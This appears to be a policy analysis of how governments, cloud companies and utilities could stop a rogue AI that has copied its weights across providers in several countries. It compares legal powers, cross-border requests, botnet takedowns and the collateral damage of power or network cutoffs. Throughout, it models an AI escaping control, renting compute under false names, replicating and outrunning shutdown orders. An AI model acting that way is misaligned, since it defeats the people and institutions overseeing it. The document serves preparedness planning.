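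The Justice Department announced that operation about six weeks after Microsoft had disclosed the attacks. A population of copies that doubled weekly would grow 64-fold in that time. Investigators would move faster against a rogue AI, but they would still have to identify the machines and test a command that removed the copies without damaging anything else. The FBI also didn't fix the underlying weakness in the email servers, so an intruder could have come back. A warrant allows investigators to act themselves, but it doesn't oblige a data centre or a utility to switch anything off.

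### New measures since the summer

The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in Congress, would give the Secretary of Homeland Security a clear power to order a shutdown. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in the House on July 23, 2026. It would require the leading developers to keep the technical ability to slow down or shut off their most powerful systems. According to Lieu's office, the Secretary could order a slowdown of a model that posed a catastrophic risk or, as a last resort, a shutdown, after consulting the Director of National Intelligence and the Commerce Department. In September the bill was still with the House Homeland Security Committee, the commentator Alex Goryachev reported.

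The bill would settle who decides when a developer refuses. But as DW describes it, the company that made or runs the AI would disable it, which assumes that the company still can. Colgan and colleagues criticize current proposals in general for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how anyone would carry out the decision. In their scenario, the developer could receive a lawful order and have no means of obeying it.

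The executive branch has chosen voluntary arrangements. An order of June 2, 2026 called for a voluntary framework for reviewing the most capable models before release and expressly created no licensing system. Just Security argued that the administration could not lawfully have made such a system compulsory without a statute. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only". Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, noted in mid-October that outsiders still did not know which models it covered. This kind of pressure on developers may well delay a release, but it gives officials no control over an AI that has already left its developer's computers.

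On September 29, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord at the White House covering internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*), so it gives no official the power to order a halt. Better internal controls could still help a willing developer find and stop its own models. OpenAI took ten days to do this in July. The White House was considering whether to turn the accord into regulation, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

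State law has so far done more to require warnings about dangerous AI than to provide for shutting it down. California's 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. It does not give the state power to order a shutdown. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

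### Acting first and litigating later

If an AI were about to kill thousands of people, many people would expect the President to order somebody to cut the power and let the courts sort out the legality afterwards. Some history supports this view. In April 1952 President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court took about eight weeks to rule that he had no authority to do so. The order against Anthropic had also been in force for 11 days before Legion sued. Either delay might give defenders enough time.

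Colgan and colleagues largely accept this for a threat to civilisation, when they expect people might quickly disregard legal and organisational obstacles. They base their argument on moderate emergencies, in which a moderately capable AI is running somewhere identifiable and no developer can shut it down. In their scenario, the agent is breaking into hospitals and extorting money. These are serious crimes, but humans commit them too, and officials would probably open a criminal investigation before they considered defying the law.

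A shutdown depends as much on the people who receive the order as on the official who gives it. Anthropic disagreed with its order but complied at once, because it faced a familiar kind of legal duty and the models were its own. A utility that blacked out a colocation building would cut off dozens of companies unconnected to the AI, which might sue. Its managers would want to know which law protected them. If no court had ever tested such a law, some managers would wait for a judge to rule before cutting the power.

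Officials will be most willing to ignore legal obstacles once the emergency is obvious. This is a particular problem for overwhelming early escalation, because by then there may be too many copies for one order to reach. While there are still few copies, even a very dangerous AI may have done little damage and may seem only a moderate threat. The exception is an AI that officials recognise as dangerous from the start. If a developer reported that its most capable model had escaped, officials might treat the situation as grave before the model had harmed anyone.

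A clear statutory power would help in the middling cases, but officials could also misuse it. Rozenshtein describes the June letter as "standardless" and based on disputed technical facts, and a faster power would also let officials act faster on wrong facts. Rasser suggests a narrow emergency power with written findings, strict time limits and court review. Under this plan, an agency would take up to 72 hours to check an urgent claim before issuing a temporary order. That seems reasonable for a weakness in a product that its maker still controls, but if a rogue AI's copies doubled daily, there would be eight times as many to find after 72 hours.

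## What happens when the copies are spread over many providers and countries?

Even with clear legal authority, a US order could reach only some of the copies of an AI that had spread abroad. Suppose an AI developed in the United States has copied its own weights and now runs as 64 copies. Sixty run on computers it rents under false names, 20 each from an American, a German and a Chinese cloud company. The other four run on hijacked private servers, one at a British university and three at companies in other countries.

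The times in this table are rough estimates. They assume that responders already know which accounts and network addresses the AI is using.

| Host | Who can see the activity | Who may stop it | What they need first | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American cloud company | The company sees the account, payments, hardware use and traffic | The company, or a US court if it refuses | A credible report that identifies the account | Hours if the company agrees, days or more through a court |
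| German cloud company | The company, as above | The company, or German authorities | A credible report, or evidence of an offence under German law | Hours if the company agrees, days to weeks by German order, months if a foreign government asks formally |
| Chinese cloud company | The company and the authorities that supervise it | The company, or Chinese authorities | A report that they believe, perhaps from a rival government | Hours if Beijing wants it done, otherwise months or never |
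| Hijacked servers | The owner may notice a slow machine, and the internet provider sees traffic | The owner, or police in that country | The owner's name, then the owner's help or a warrant | Days to weeks for each machine |

If all three cloud companies acted on the first day, they would remove 60 of the 64 copies. The remaining four would need only four doublings to get back to 64, which would take four days if they doubled daily and four weeks if they doubled weekly. If the Chinese company did nothing, 24 copies would remain, and they would need fewer than one and a half doublings to get back to 64. In practice the recovery would probably be slower, because the survivors would have to find new machines while cloud companies were watching for them.

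The companies would also do better to act at the same time. If the American company cut off its copies on Monday and the German company followed on Wednesday, the copies in Germany would have two days to move. But waiting until every company is ready gives all the copies more time.

### What cloud companies may do, and what they know

The quickest way to stop a copy running on a rented computer is usually to persuade the provider to suspend the account. Amazon Web Services' standard customer agreement, for example, lets the company do this as soon as it notifies the customer, if it decides the account poses a security risk to anyone or could be fraudulent. Other large providers have similar terms. No court has to approve the suspension, and a false name would often be reason enough.

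These terms allow a company to act but don't require it to. Suspending the wrong account may take a hospital's booking system offline, so the company's staff will want evidence first. They may find little themselves, because they don't normally look inside customers' machines. They can see how much hardware a customer rents and where its traffic goes, but a rogue copy of a large model may look the same as one run by an ordinary business. If the customer is a reseller, the cloud company may not even know who is using the computer. The company therefore depends on an outside report that gives a network address and a time.

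Suspending an account usually leaves the weights on the rented disk, which is useful to investigators, but someone has to make sure the AI cannot reach the weights from another account.

Cloud companies know less about their customers than banks do. A new customer typically gives an email address, a phone number and a payment card. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed making American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers, but it had not adopted the rule when the Biden administration ended a year later. Chinese cloud companies generally check identities, because Chinese law requires real names for many online services. Large providers also tend to limit how many AI chips a new customer can rent until staff approve more. They do this mainly to manage scarce hardware, but it is also a useful check.

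*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) recommends strong identity checks at cloud companies, financial services and websites where people hire freelancers, since a rogue AI might use all three. Such checks would make renting servers slower and riskier for an AI, but wouldn't stop one that had a stolen identity or a human accomplice. North Korean IT workers have used false identities to pass employers' checks, which often include an interview.

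### Asking another country for help

If a foreign company won't cooperate, investigators have to turn to legal instruments that governments designed mainly for collecting evidence.

| Instrument | What it obtains | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual legal assistance | Evidence, searches and seizures by the other country's authorities | Often 6 to 24 months |
| Budapest Convention, urgent preservation | A promise that existing data will not disappear, for at least 60 days | Days, sometimes hours |
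| US CLOUD Act | Data that a provider under US jurisdiction controls, wherever it is stored | The order sets the deadline |
| EU electronic evidence rules | Data from providers that offer services in the EU | 10 days, or 8 hours in an emergency |

Prosecutors traditionally seek help from other countries through mutual legal assistance. A prosecutor sends a request to a central office at home, which passes it to its counterpart abroad. That office then finds a local court or police force to carry it out. A Council of Europe committee found in 2014 that replies normally took six months to two years. Even if the copies doubled only once a week, they would run short of machines long before a reply arrived.

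Under the Budapest Convention, a 2001 treaty on cybercrime, each member country keeps a contact point open around the clock. Other members can ask it to have data preserved so that the data isn't lost before a formal request arrives. A later protocol adds faster disclosure in emergencies, but it takes effect only after five countries have ratified it, and by the end of 2023 only Serbia and Japan had. China has not joined the convention.

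The 2018 CLOUD Act would let US investigators obtain the American company's data even if it were stored in Ireland. It wouldn't help with the German or Chinese company unless that company did enough business in the United States to fall under US jurisdiction. The Act also allows agreements that let foreign investigators send orders directly to American providers. The agreement with the United Kingdom took effect in October 2022, and the one with Australia in January 2024. British investigators may not use the UK agreement to target people in the United States, which makes it harder to use when they don't know who is behind an account.

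The EU's rules, which have applied only since August 18, 2026, are the fastest on paper. A German prosecutor can now send an order directly to a provider's representative in another EU country. This covers American companies that do business in the EU, although US law may still forbid them to hand over the contents of communications. Providers ordinarily have ten days to comply, or eight hours if there is an imminent threat to somebody's life or safety, including through an attack on critical infrastructure. An AI that was quietly copying itself and had hurt nobody might not qualify as an emergency, so the ten-day deadline would apply just when speed mattered most.

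Most of these measures don't stop a machine. A preservation order protects the records but leaves the computer running, and investigators can use a production order to find out who paid for it. Those records could help them find further accounts and addresses. Only mutual legal assistance can lead to a seizure, and it is the slowest of the four.

Informal contact may achieve more than a formal request. A 2018 Chinese law forbids companies from giving evidence to foreign criminal investigators without official approval, but it probably doesn't prevent a company from suspending a fraudulent account after a phone call from another company's security team. The suspension would stop the copies running on that account, though the caller would learn nothing about it.

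### Emergency powers in the EU

The European Commission has a new power that sounds stronger than any of these instruments. Under the AI Act, it may ask the provider of a general-purpose model (one that can do many kinds of task) to restrict the model's supply, withdraw it or recall it (European Commission, *Article 93*). A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). The Commission's enforcement powers have applied since August 2, 2026, a year after the duties they enforce. But the Commission describes talks with companies as its first choice (*The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*).

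The Commission can skip the talks in an emergency. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets it order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, when there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the provider appears to have broken the Act. Providers get at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings, but that step comes later, before a fine. The regulation entered into force on August 10, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. A month later, after the summer's incidents with AI agents, a Commission spokesman raised the possibility of a recall. Cornelißen (2026) describes this as new in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.

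However, a recall is an instruction to a company, like the US order against Anthropic, so it would not affect the 20 copies in Germany. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research before their release, so the Act may not cover a model like the unreleased one behind most of the July attack on Hugging Face.

The Commission could also be slow to hear of an escape. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the July attack from a company's blog post. A voluntary code that most of the large developers have signed gives them five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, and two days if an incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. Copies that doubled daily would multiply 32-fold in five days. *EU AI Act enforcement starts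 Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the powers took effect, which is few for assessing the world's most advanced models, let alone for tracking down copies in data centres.

### Emergency planning in China

China has added AI security incidents to the emergency system it already uses for earthquakes and epidemics. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that the National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists them. In September 2025 a national standards committee issued response guidelines for generative AI services. The guidelines sort incidents into ten types and four levels of severity, and divide the response into prevention, early warning, rescue and recovery.

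The guidelines are voluntary and cover companies that offer AI services, so they are better suited to a developer's chatbot malfunctioning than to a foreign AI renting computers under a false name. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues consider the country's preparations for catastrophic incidents underdeveloped. They suggest that the authorities and computing providers watch for signs of rogue replication, and that providers cut off any hardware where they find it.

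Chinese officials may not need a special AI power, though. When an AI agent called OpenClaw became popular in early 2026, central regulators quickly restricted its use in government agencies and state-owned companies over concerns about data security. The Cybersecurity Law also allows the government to temporarily restrict network communications in a particular area during a major security incident. If Beijing believed that the 20 copies were dangerous, it could probably have them switched off within hours. Convincing it would be harder, especially if the warning came from Washington during a dispute in which each side suspected the other of cyberattacks.

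### The gaps in the United Kingdom

The United Kingdom has respected AI researchers in government but no law designed to stop an AI. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on November 18, a House of Commons committee identified ten gaps. The government has no specific power to restrict or halt the deployment of a model, and companies have no duty to report incidents. The committee also noted that most of the leading developers are American or Chinese and so beyond the reach of UK law.

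Labour MP Alex Sobel's proposed amendment to a cybersecurity bill would allow regulations letting a minister order the shutdown of data centres, or of AI systems in them, during an emergency. Operators would have to install equipment for this and hold regular exercises, according to Computer Weekly.

In September the government rejected the idea, saying that the country "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’*). Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026) quotes a BBC report of the government's reasoning that blocking a model in Britain achieves little if it stays available elsewhere. This is a good objection to blocking access to a foreign model, but a weaker one to shutting down copies running in a British data centre, because those copies would stop even if others survived abroad. In the invented case, the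 only copy in Britain is on a university's server, which might not count as a data centre.

Ministers remain open to some new powers. A week before the rejection, Howse (2026) reported in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* that ministers were exploring ways to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threaten national security. According to Smith's (2026) commentary, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, the government tabled a clause in October that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. Inspection might reveal a danger earlier, but it wouldn't stop copies that had already escaped. For now, ministers might have to fall back on the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which lets them make temporary regulations when an event threatens serious harm to people and existing law is not enough.

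In *Artificial intelligence update*, the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), told Parliament that these risks are "inherently transnational" and that no country can deal with them alone. He also announced a government team to respond to incidents with AI agents, which shares £115 million with a programme on AI and biological threats. But the government also wants to limit international information sharing under the cybersecurity bill to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. British officials could then share information by this route with American and German officials, but not with Chinese officials, whose orders could reach 20 of the 64 copies.

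Governments would also have to agree that there was an emergency. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. The US, the EU, the UK and China could see the same evidence and decide to act on different days.

### Conficker, 2008 to 2010

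Defenders have organised worldwide action against spreading software before. One target was Conficker, a worm, which is a program that spreads from computer to computer by itself. It appeared in November 2008, about four weeks after Microsoft released a fix for the weakness it used, and infected millions of Windows computers. These formed a botnet, a network of hijacked machines under someone else's control.

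Machines infected with the Conficker worm checked web addresses for instructions. They generated these addresses from the date, at first 250 new ones each day. Researchers worked out the method, so they could predict the addresses and register or block them before the worm's owners could use them. Microsoft and other companies formed the Conficker Working Group with researchers and ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet names.

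In early March 2009 a new version appeared that would generate 50,000 addresses a day from April 1, spread over the national domains of more than 100 countries. The group had about four weeks to find each domain's registry and persuade it to block thousands of addresses. It largely succeeded, though it mostly had no legal power to insist.

The task was so demanding because each infected machine tried 500 of the 50,000 addresses each day. If the worm's owners got hold of a single address, they could reach about 1% of the machines that day. If defenders missed 1% of the addresses and the owners registered them all, the chance that a given machine would find at least one was

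1 − 0.99^500 ≈ 99%

Persuading 99 registries out of 100 might therefore have achieved very little.

The new version could also pass updates directly from one infected machine to another. In the second week of April, an update reached some machines this way and installed software for sending spam and selling fake antivirus programs. The working group had seized no servers and caught nobody. In its 2010 review, the group considered its main success to be keeping the botnet's owners from using it, and its main failure to be not cleaning up the infected computers, millions of which still carried the worm.

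### Emotet, 2021

Police had much more control over the operation against Emotet, a botnet that spread through email attachments and whose operators sold other criminals access to the infected computers. In late January 2021, authorities in the Netherlands, Germany, France, Lithuania, Canada, the United States, the United Kingdom and Ukraine jointly took over its servers, which Europol said numbered several hundred worldwide. German investigators had opened their case 29 months earlier, in August 2018.

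The police used the botnet's own update system to send infected computers a replacement file from servers now under police control. The file cut the computers off from the criminals and, on April 25, removed Emotet from them. The US Justice Department estimated that Emotet had infected more than 1.6 million computers in the preceding months. In Ukraine, police searched the homes of people suspected of keeping the servers running.

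But some of the people behind Emotet were still free, and they still had the code. On November 14, less than ten months after the takedown, the German security company G DATA saw a new version arriving on computers in another botnet, TrickBot, which had survived an attempt by Microsoft and others to shut it down in October 2020. By March 2022, researchers at Lumen, a network company, had counted about 130,000 computers in the new Emotet network. The takedown had given potential victims most of a year without Emotet and left its successor much smaller. That is a good result against criminals, but it would be a poor one against a rogue AI.

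### Where the comparison fails

Neither method would work well against independent AI copies. Conficker's infected machines were of little use to the worm's operators without orders, so blocking the orders protected people even though the worm survived. An AI copy can decide for itself what to do next. Emotet's machines installed any update that came from the right server, but AI copies need not have a central server. Even four weeks of preparation, let alone 29 months, would be too long if the copies double every few days, although governments would presumably assign far more people to a rogue AI than to a spam network.

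AI copies have one large disadvantage compared with Emotet, which could run unnoticed on almost any office computer. A large model needs hardware that most people don't own. Suppose the model has a trillion weights, each stored in one byte, so that it takes up 1,000 gigabytes. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip for data centres, holds 80 gigabytes, so each copy needs at least 13 chips, which together can draw about 9 kilowatts, as much as several homes. The 64 copies would need 832 chips. At $2 per chip per hour, the 20 copies at one cloud company would cost about $12,500 a day, and whoever paid would leave a trail.

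The AI's weights are slow to move over an ordinary connection. Uploading 1,000 gigabytes at 100 megabits per second takes about 22 hours, and the computer's owner might notice. Between data centres with a connection 100 times faster, the same transfer takes about 13 minutes and may look like routine traffic.

This makes copies of a large model easier to find than a botnet, but still not easy. The 832 chips would be a tiny share of the millions of AI chips that companies have installed. Storing each weight in half a byte would cut the number of chips needed from 13 to seven, though it usually lowers quality somewhat. Developers also keep finding ways to get similar abilities from smaller models, some of which run on a good home computer. An AI could set up a smaller, less capable copy where a full one wouldn't fit.

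Barnett and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and favour being able to halt AI development, expect the outcome to depend on where the copies run. If the copies are in a few data centres, responders can locate them and switch them off fairly easily. If they have spread over home computers or a botnet, finding them could be "effectively impossible". The remaining options that Barnett and colleagues list for further research include shutting down parts of the electrical grid and using electromagnetic pulses to disable electronics over a wide area, but they doubt whether even these would work.

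## What does cutting off computing or electricity do to everyone else?

Switching off a rogue AI's computers would be fairly harmless if nobody else used them. But in a cloud data centre, other customers may share the same machines, network addresses and login systems, so how many people a cutoff hurts depends on how precisely defenders can locate the copies.

In the invented case, 20 copies are running at the American cloud company. Each needs at least 13 AI chips, and providers usually install eight to a server, so the copies would occupy about 40 servers. If the company knows which account rents them, it can suspend that account and hardly anyone else will notice. If it knows only that the copies are somewhere in one region (a group of nearby data centres that can back each other up), it may have to switch off many thousands of servers to stop those 40.

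| What defenders switch off | Who else loses service |
|---|---|
| One account | The account holder's own customers, if the AI hijacked a real business's account |
| One server | Any other customers whose virtual machines run on it |
| One internet address | Every website that uses the address |
| One login system | Everyone who signs in through it, sometimes in other countries |
| One data centre | Every customer in the building without a working backup elsewhere |
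| One region | All of these, plus customers whose only backup was in the same region |

Cloud services also depend on one another in ways that their owners don't always know about. They often find out during an outage.

### Amazon Web Services, October 2025

Late on October 19, 2025, a single blank entry in an address directory started an outage of more than 14 hours at Amazon Web Services (AWS). Other programs used the entry to reach DynamoDB, a database service in northern Virginia that many other AWS services depend on. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1)*, three copies of a program could each update the entry. One copy fell behind and installed an old version just after another had installed a new one. The copy that had installed the new version then deleted old versions, including the one now in use, which left the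 entry blank.

Engineers restored the entry in under three hours, but by then the system that manages AWS's physical servers had lost contact with many of them. It tried to reconnect to so many at once that its attempts expired before they finished. AWS had no established procedure for this. Customers had trouble starting new machines until early afternoon, and AWS did not finish repairing some databases until 28 hours after the outage began. Defenders could run into the same problem when they lift a cutoff, because large systems don't always recover as soon as the original fault is fixed.

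Signal stopped working, Slack and Zoom had problems, and thousands of other websites and apps failed, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What caused the large AWS outage?*. For about an hour and a half, customers of one AWS data-analysis service could not run queries with a common type of login anywhere in the world, because a defect made the software check user groups in Virginia, where the outage was centered.

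Virtual machines that were already running in Virginia kept working normally throughout. Any copies of a rogue AI on them would probably have kept running too, while legitimate customers on other continents could not log in.

### The fire in Daejeon, September 2025

On September 26, 2025, a fire broke out during work on lithium-ion batteries at a South Korean government data centre in Daejeon. It directly damaged 96 computer systems. Red Hot Cyber's *A single data center on fire, an entire country in digital blackout* (2025) describes how officials then shut down hundreds more to prevent further damage. Most of the outage therefore came from the deliberate shutdown.

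The data centre fire in South Korea cut people off from the main portal for public services, the mobile identity app, and the post office's mail and banking services. It also affected the customs, police and fire agencies, according to Free Malaysia Today's *South Korea restores some services after data centre fire* (2025). The fire disabled the national system for tracking infectious diseases too. Its backup in other regions was still under development, so health officials had to collect reports by other means.

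Asia Business Daily's *Number of Systems Affected by NIRS Fire Revised to 709* reported that the government first counted 647 halted systems, then corrected the figure to 709 nearly two weeks later. If the owner of a data centre needs that long to list what was running in it, an official deciding on an emergency cutoff is unlikely to know which systems the cutoff will stop.

By the time of the correction, 27.2% of the systems, or about 193, were working again. The fire had damaged 96 systems, so at least 420 undamaged ones were still down. Full recovery took 95 days, according to Asia Business Daily's *'NIRS Fire' Fully Restored After 95 Days... Government to Overhaul Infrastructure*. A cutoff that damaged no equipment should be quicker to reverse, but judging by those 420 systems, it could still take weeks.

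### Microsoft 365, November 2026

The failure of Microsoft's email and office services on November 12, 2026, is probably that year's most useful case for anyone planning a partial cutoff, because removing some servers led to the loss of most of the others. A software update in July had introduced a bug that appeared only under heavy load. Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* (2026) reports that nearly 14% of the capacity of a set of network gateway servers was already out of service that day, which did no harm by itself. The load then rose as Microsoft's Teams app moved its traffic onto the same servers and the busiest hours of the American working day began.

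When some servers stalled, the traffic system sent their users to healthy servers, which became overloaded and stalled too. In under two hours, more than 80% of the gateway servers had stopped responding, and the barriers that should have confined the trouble to one region failed. Engineers brought servers back, but they stalled again when users returned.

If defenders switched off one data centre, its customers' traffic would also move to other data centres, which would usually handle it. But Microsoft had run the faulty update worldwide for more than three months without a problem, so past reliability would have been a poor guide.

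Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) lists more than a dozen services affected by the outage, including Defender, which companies use to detect intruders, and Intune, which they use to manage employees' devices. Losing either during a hunt for a rogue AI would hurt the defenders. *Massive Microsoft outage disrupts businesses, government agencies worldwide* (Deutscher, 2026) reports delayed court cases and problems at hospitals, schools and public transport agencies.

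Customers can protect themselves by keeping a second copy of their systems in another data centre, but a cutoff might disable both. On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones hit AWS data centres in the Gulf. AWS divides a region into separate zones so that one can take over if another fails. The strikes disabled two of the three zones in the United Arab Emirates at once, and the standard backup plans failed, according to TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*. Banking, payment, ride-sharing and food-delivery services went down. The same plans would fail if a whole region were switched off to stop a rogue AI.

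### Insured losses, total losses and injuries

Published figures for the cost of an outage often cover only expected insurance payouts, which are usually much less than the total economic loss. Neither figure includes most of the harm to people.

| Outage | Time to recover | Insured loss | Wider economic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, October 2025 | About 14.5 hours, longer for some databases | $38 million to $581 million (CyberCube) | $500 million to $650 million in direct losses to US companies (Parametrix) |
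| Daejeon, September 2025 | 95 days | No comparable estimate | No overall estimate |
| Microsoft 365, November 2026 | About 18 hours of severe disruption, 38 in total | Under $100 million to $700 million, depending on the estimator | No overall estimate |

*Insurance Loss Estimates for Microsoft Outage Range From $100M to $700M* (Howard, 2026) is the source for the insured figures for the Microsoft outage. The analytics company CyberCube gave the lowest estimate and the insurance broker Acrisure the highest, and the two differed by a factor of seven or more. Policies of this kind commonly pay nothing for the first eight to 12 hours, and some do not cover accidental failures at another company. Many also exclude losses from government orders, so insurers might pay little after a deliberate cutoff, leaving customers to bear nearly all of the cost.

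These events and the CrowdStrike update of 2024 each did far less damage than the $1 trillion that the earlier calculations assumed for a rogue AI. But they were all accidents, and people were trying to end them as fast as they could.

Injuries are harder to count because their link to the outage can be indirect. On November 13, during the Microsoft outage, an automatic system at a hotel in Brühl, Germany, put too much chlorine into a swimming pool. Fifteen guests were hurt and four went to hospital, according to EconoTimes' *German Hotel Operator Says Chlorine Alert Failed Amid Microsoft Outage; 15 Hurt* (2026). The dosing fault caused the injuries, but the hotel's operator said that a warning email had not arrived because of the outage. A list of services to exempt from a cutoff would probably not have included a hotel pool.

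### Seizing names and blocking addresses

Defenders can try to cut only the connections that a rogue AI uses, rather than switching off computers. But a court order written to target only those connections can still block many others.

In June 2014 a US federal court in Nevada let Microsoft take control of more than 20 internet domains belonging to No-IP. No-IP provides fixed names for computers whose addresses keep changing, such as one that runs a home security camera. Criminals were using some of these names to control infected computers. Microsoft asked for the order without warning No-IP, and planned to intercept traffic for the criminals' names while letting all other traffic through.

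Microsoft had listed more than 18,000 malicious names. No-IP said that only about 2,000 of them were still active. It also said that about four million names, belonging to 1.8 million customers, had stopped working because Microsoft's servers could not handle the traffic. Microsoft acknowledged that a technical error had cut off some innocent customers, but said it had restored service to all of them within about a day, which No-IP disputed. If No-IP's counts are right, the operation cut off more than 200 names for each one on Microsoft's list, or about 2,000 for each listed name that was still active.

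Costin Raiu of Kaspersky estimated that the seizure disrupted about a quarter of the advanced hacking groups the company was tracking. Microsoft returned the domains within days and accepted in a July settlement with No-IP that No-IP had not knowingly helped the criminals. No-IP said it would have removed the malicious names if Microsoft had asked. Asking first might have spared nearly all of the customers, though it would have been slower if No-IP had not cooperated.

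In a more recent example from Spain, the people who ordered the blocks knew that the addresses were shared. In December 2024 a court in Barcelona allowed LaLiga, the Spanish football league, to have internet providers block addresses that carried pirated matches. Many of these addresses belong to Cloudflare, which relays traffic between websites and their visitors and puts large numbers of unrelated sites behind one address. Providers used to see which site a visitor wanted and could block only that one. Cloudflare had begun encrypting this information, so from February 2025 providers blocked the whole address during matches.

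LaLiga has said that about 3,000 addresses are blocked each weekend. Small businesses, software developers and other users with no connection to football complained that they couldn't reach sites they relied on during matches. Cloudflare and the organisers of a Spanish security conference asked the court to cancel the order. The court refused in March 2025, finding that they had not proved the harm. LaLiga argues that Cloudflare is responsible because it shelters the pirates and could remove them itself.

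If a rogue AI sent its traffic through somebody else's server, as agents did during the July attack on Hugging Face, responders might want to block that server's address. This would also disconnect everyone else using that address for as long as the block lasted, while the AI could look for another relay. Users in Spain know that blocks imposed during football matches will end after the match, but users affected by a block against a rogue AI might not know when service would return.

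An emergency cut-off could also disconnect more than anyone ordered. In February 2026 a Cloudflare clean-up program treated an empty value as an instruction to remove every block of customers' addresses it could find. It withdrew about 1,100 blocks, a quarter of those in the service, before engineers stopped it, and the outage lasted six hours. Haranas (2026), in *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026*, adds that the problem was hard to diagnose because those who lost service might not have realised that they depended on Cloudflare.

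### Who loses power first

Cutting the electricity to a data centre usually doesn't stop the computers, because batteries take over at once and diesel generators start soon afterwards. Colgan and colleagues point to two recent events in which backup power kept data centres running after they lost their connection to the grid.

Large groups of data centres near Washington have switched to their own generators at least three times since 2024. Northern Virginia has more than 200 data centres within 30 square miles, and together they use about as much electricity as Boston. In July 2024 a power line failed, and 60 of them switched to generators to protect their equipment, according to Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Big Tech’s data center boom poses new risk to US grid operators* (2025). About 40 did the same in February 2025.

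The grid was in more danger than the computers. Electricity supply has to match demand at all times, so when a large user suddenly stops drawing power, the operator has to reduce supply quickly or risk damaging equipment. Mike Bryson, who oversees operations at PJM, the grid operator for 13 eastern and midwestern states, said the first two events had caused "concern" but no emergency. PJ Media (2026) reported in March that he worried about what would happen if 3,000 megawatts of demand were lost at once.

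Later in 2026, another power line failed outside Washington. Data centres using 3,100 megawatts switched to backup power within about 30 seconds, and the grid needed 11 minutes to settle, according to ZURB. 404 Media's *Data Centers Are Easy to Build* reported that lights flickered in homes from Washington to Chicago. An order to disconnect all of these data centres at once would disturb the grid similarly, while the computers inside kept running on backup power.

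A utility could avoid the jolt by disconnecting them in stages. It could also disconnect a single site with little effect on the grid, since a typical large data centre uses 100 to 300 megawatts. The engineering firm HDR says a 100-megawatt site will probably need a substation, preferably with two independent supply lines. If the substation serves nobody else, the utility can open both lines without blacking out the neighbours. Smaller sites are more likely to share a local supply with homes and offices. In the invented case, the hijacked server at a British university is probably on the same supply as laboratories and student housing. Cutting that supply would black out some of them immediately, even if a battery kept the server running.

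Cutting off electricity to a whole area would be worse. On April 28, 2025, an accidental blackout left most of mainland Spain and Portugal without electricity, in many places for ten hours or more. Trains stopped, traffic lights went out and mobile networks failed as their batteries ran down, while large data centres kept running on generators. News reports linked at least seven deaths in Spain to it, including those of a family apparently poisoned by fumes from a home generator. If someone had ordered the blackout to stop an AI in a Madrid data centre, most of the city would have lost power before the data centre did.

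Kelly, in *The Diesel Dilemma Series*, writes that backup generators typically have enough fuel on site to run for 48 hours. Kelly works for a company that sells an alternative to diesel, so has a reason to make the supply sound short, but the figure is a reasonable guide. If sending a large model's weights between well-connected data centres takes 13 minutes, as estimated earlier, an AI could send more than 200 copies of itself elsewhere in those 48 hours, one after another, unless somebody had also cut the network.

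The operator can extend the 48 hours with fuel deliveries. A 100-megawatt site would burn roughly 1.3 million litres of diesel in two days, or about 40 road tankers, which police could stop at the gate. But officials who control the gate could also send someone in to turn off the servers, which would make the power cut unnecessary.

Some AI data centres may soon hardly need the grid. Occam Edge's *Dark Gigawatts* counts more than ten gigawatts of generating capacity that companies have announced for the sites of 12 large American AI projects, though outsiders can't tell how much of it is running. A utility could do little to shut down a site that makes its own electricity, but officials could perhaps cut off its gas.

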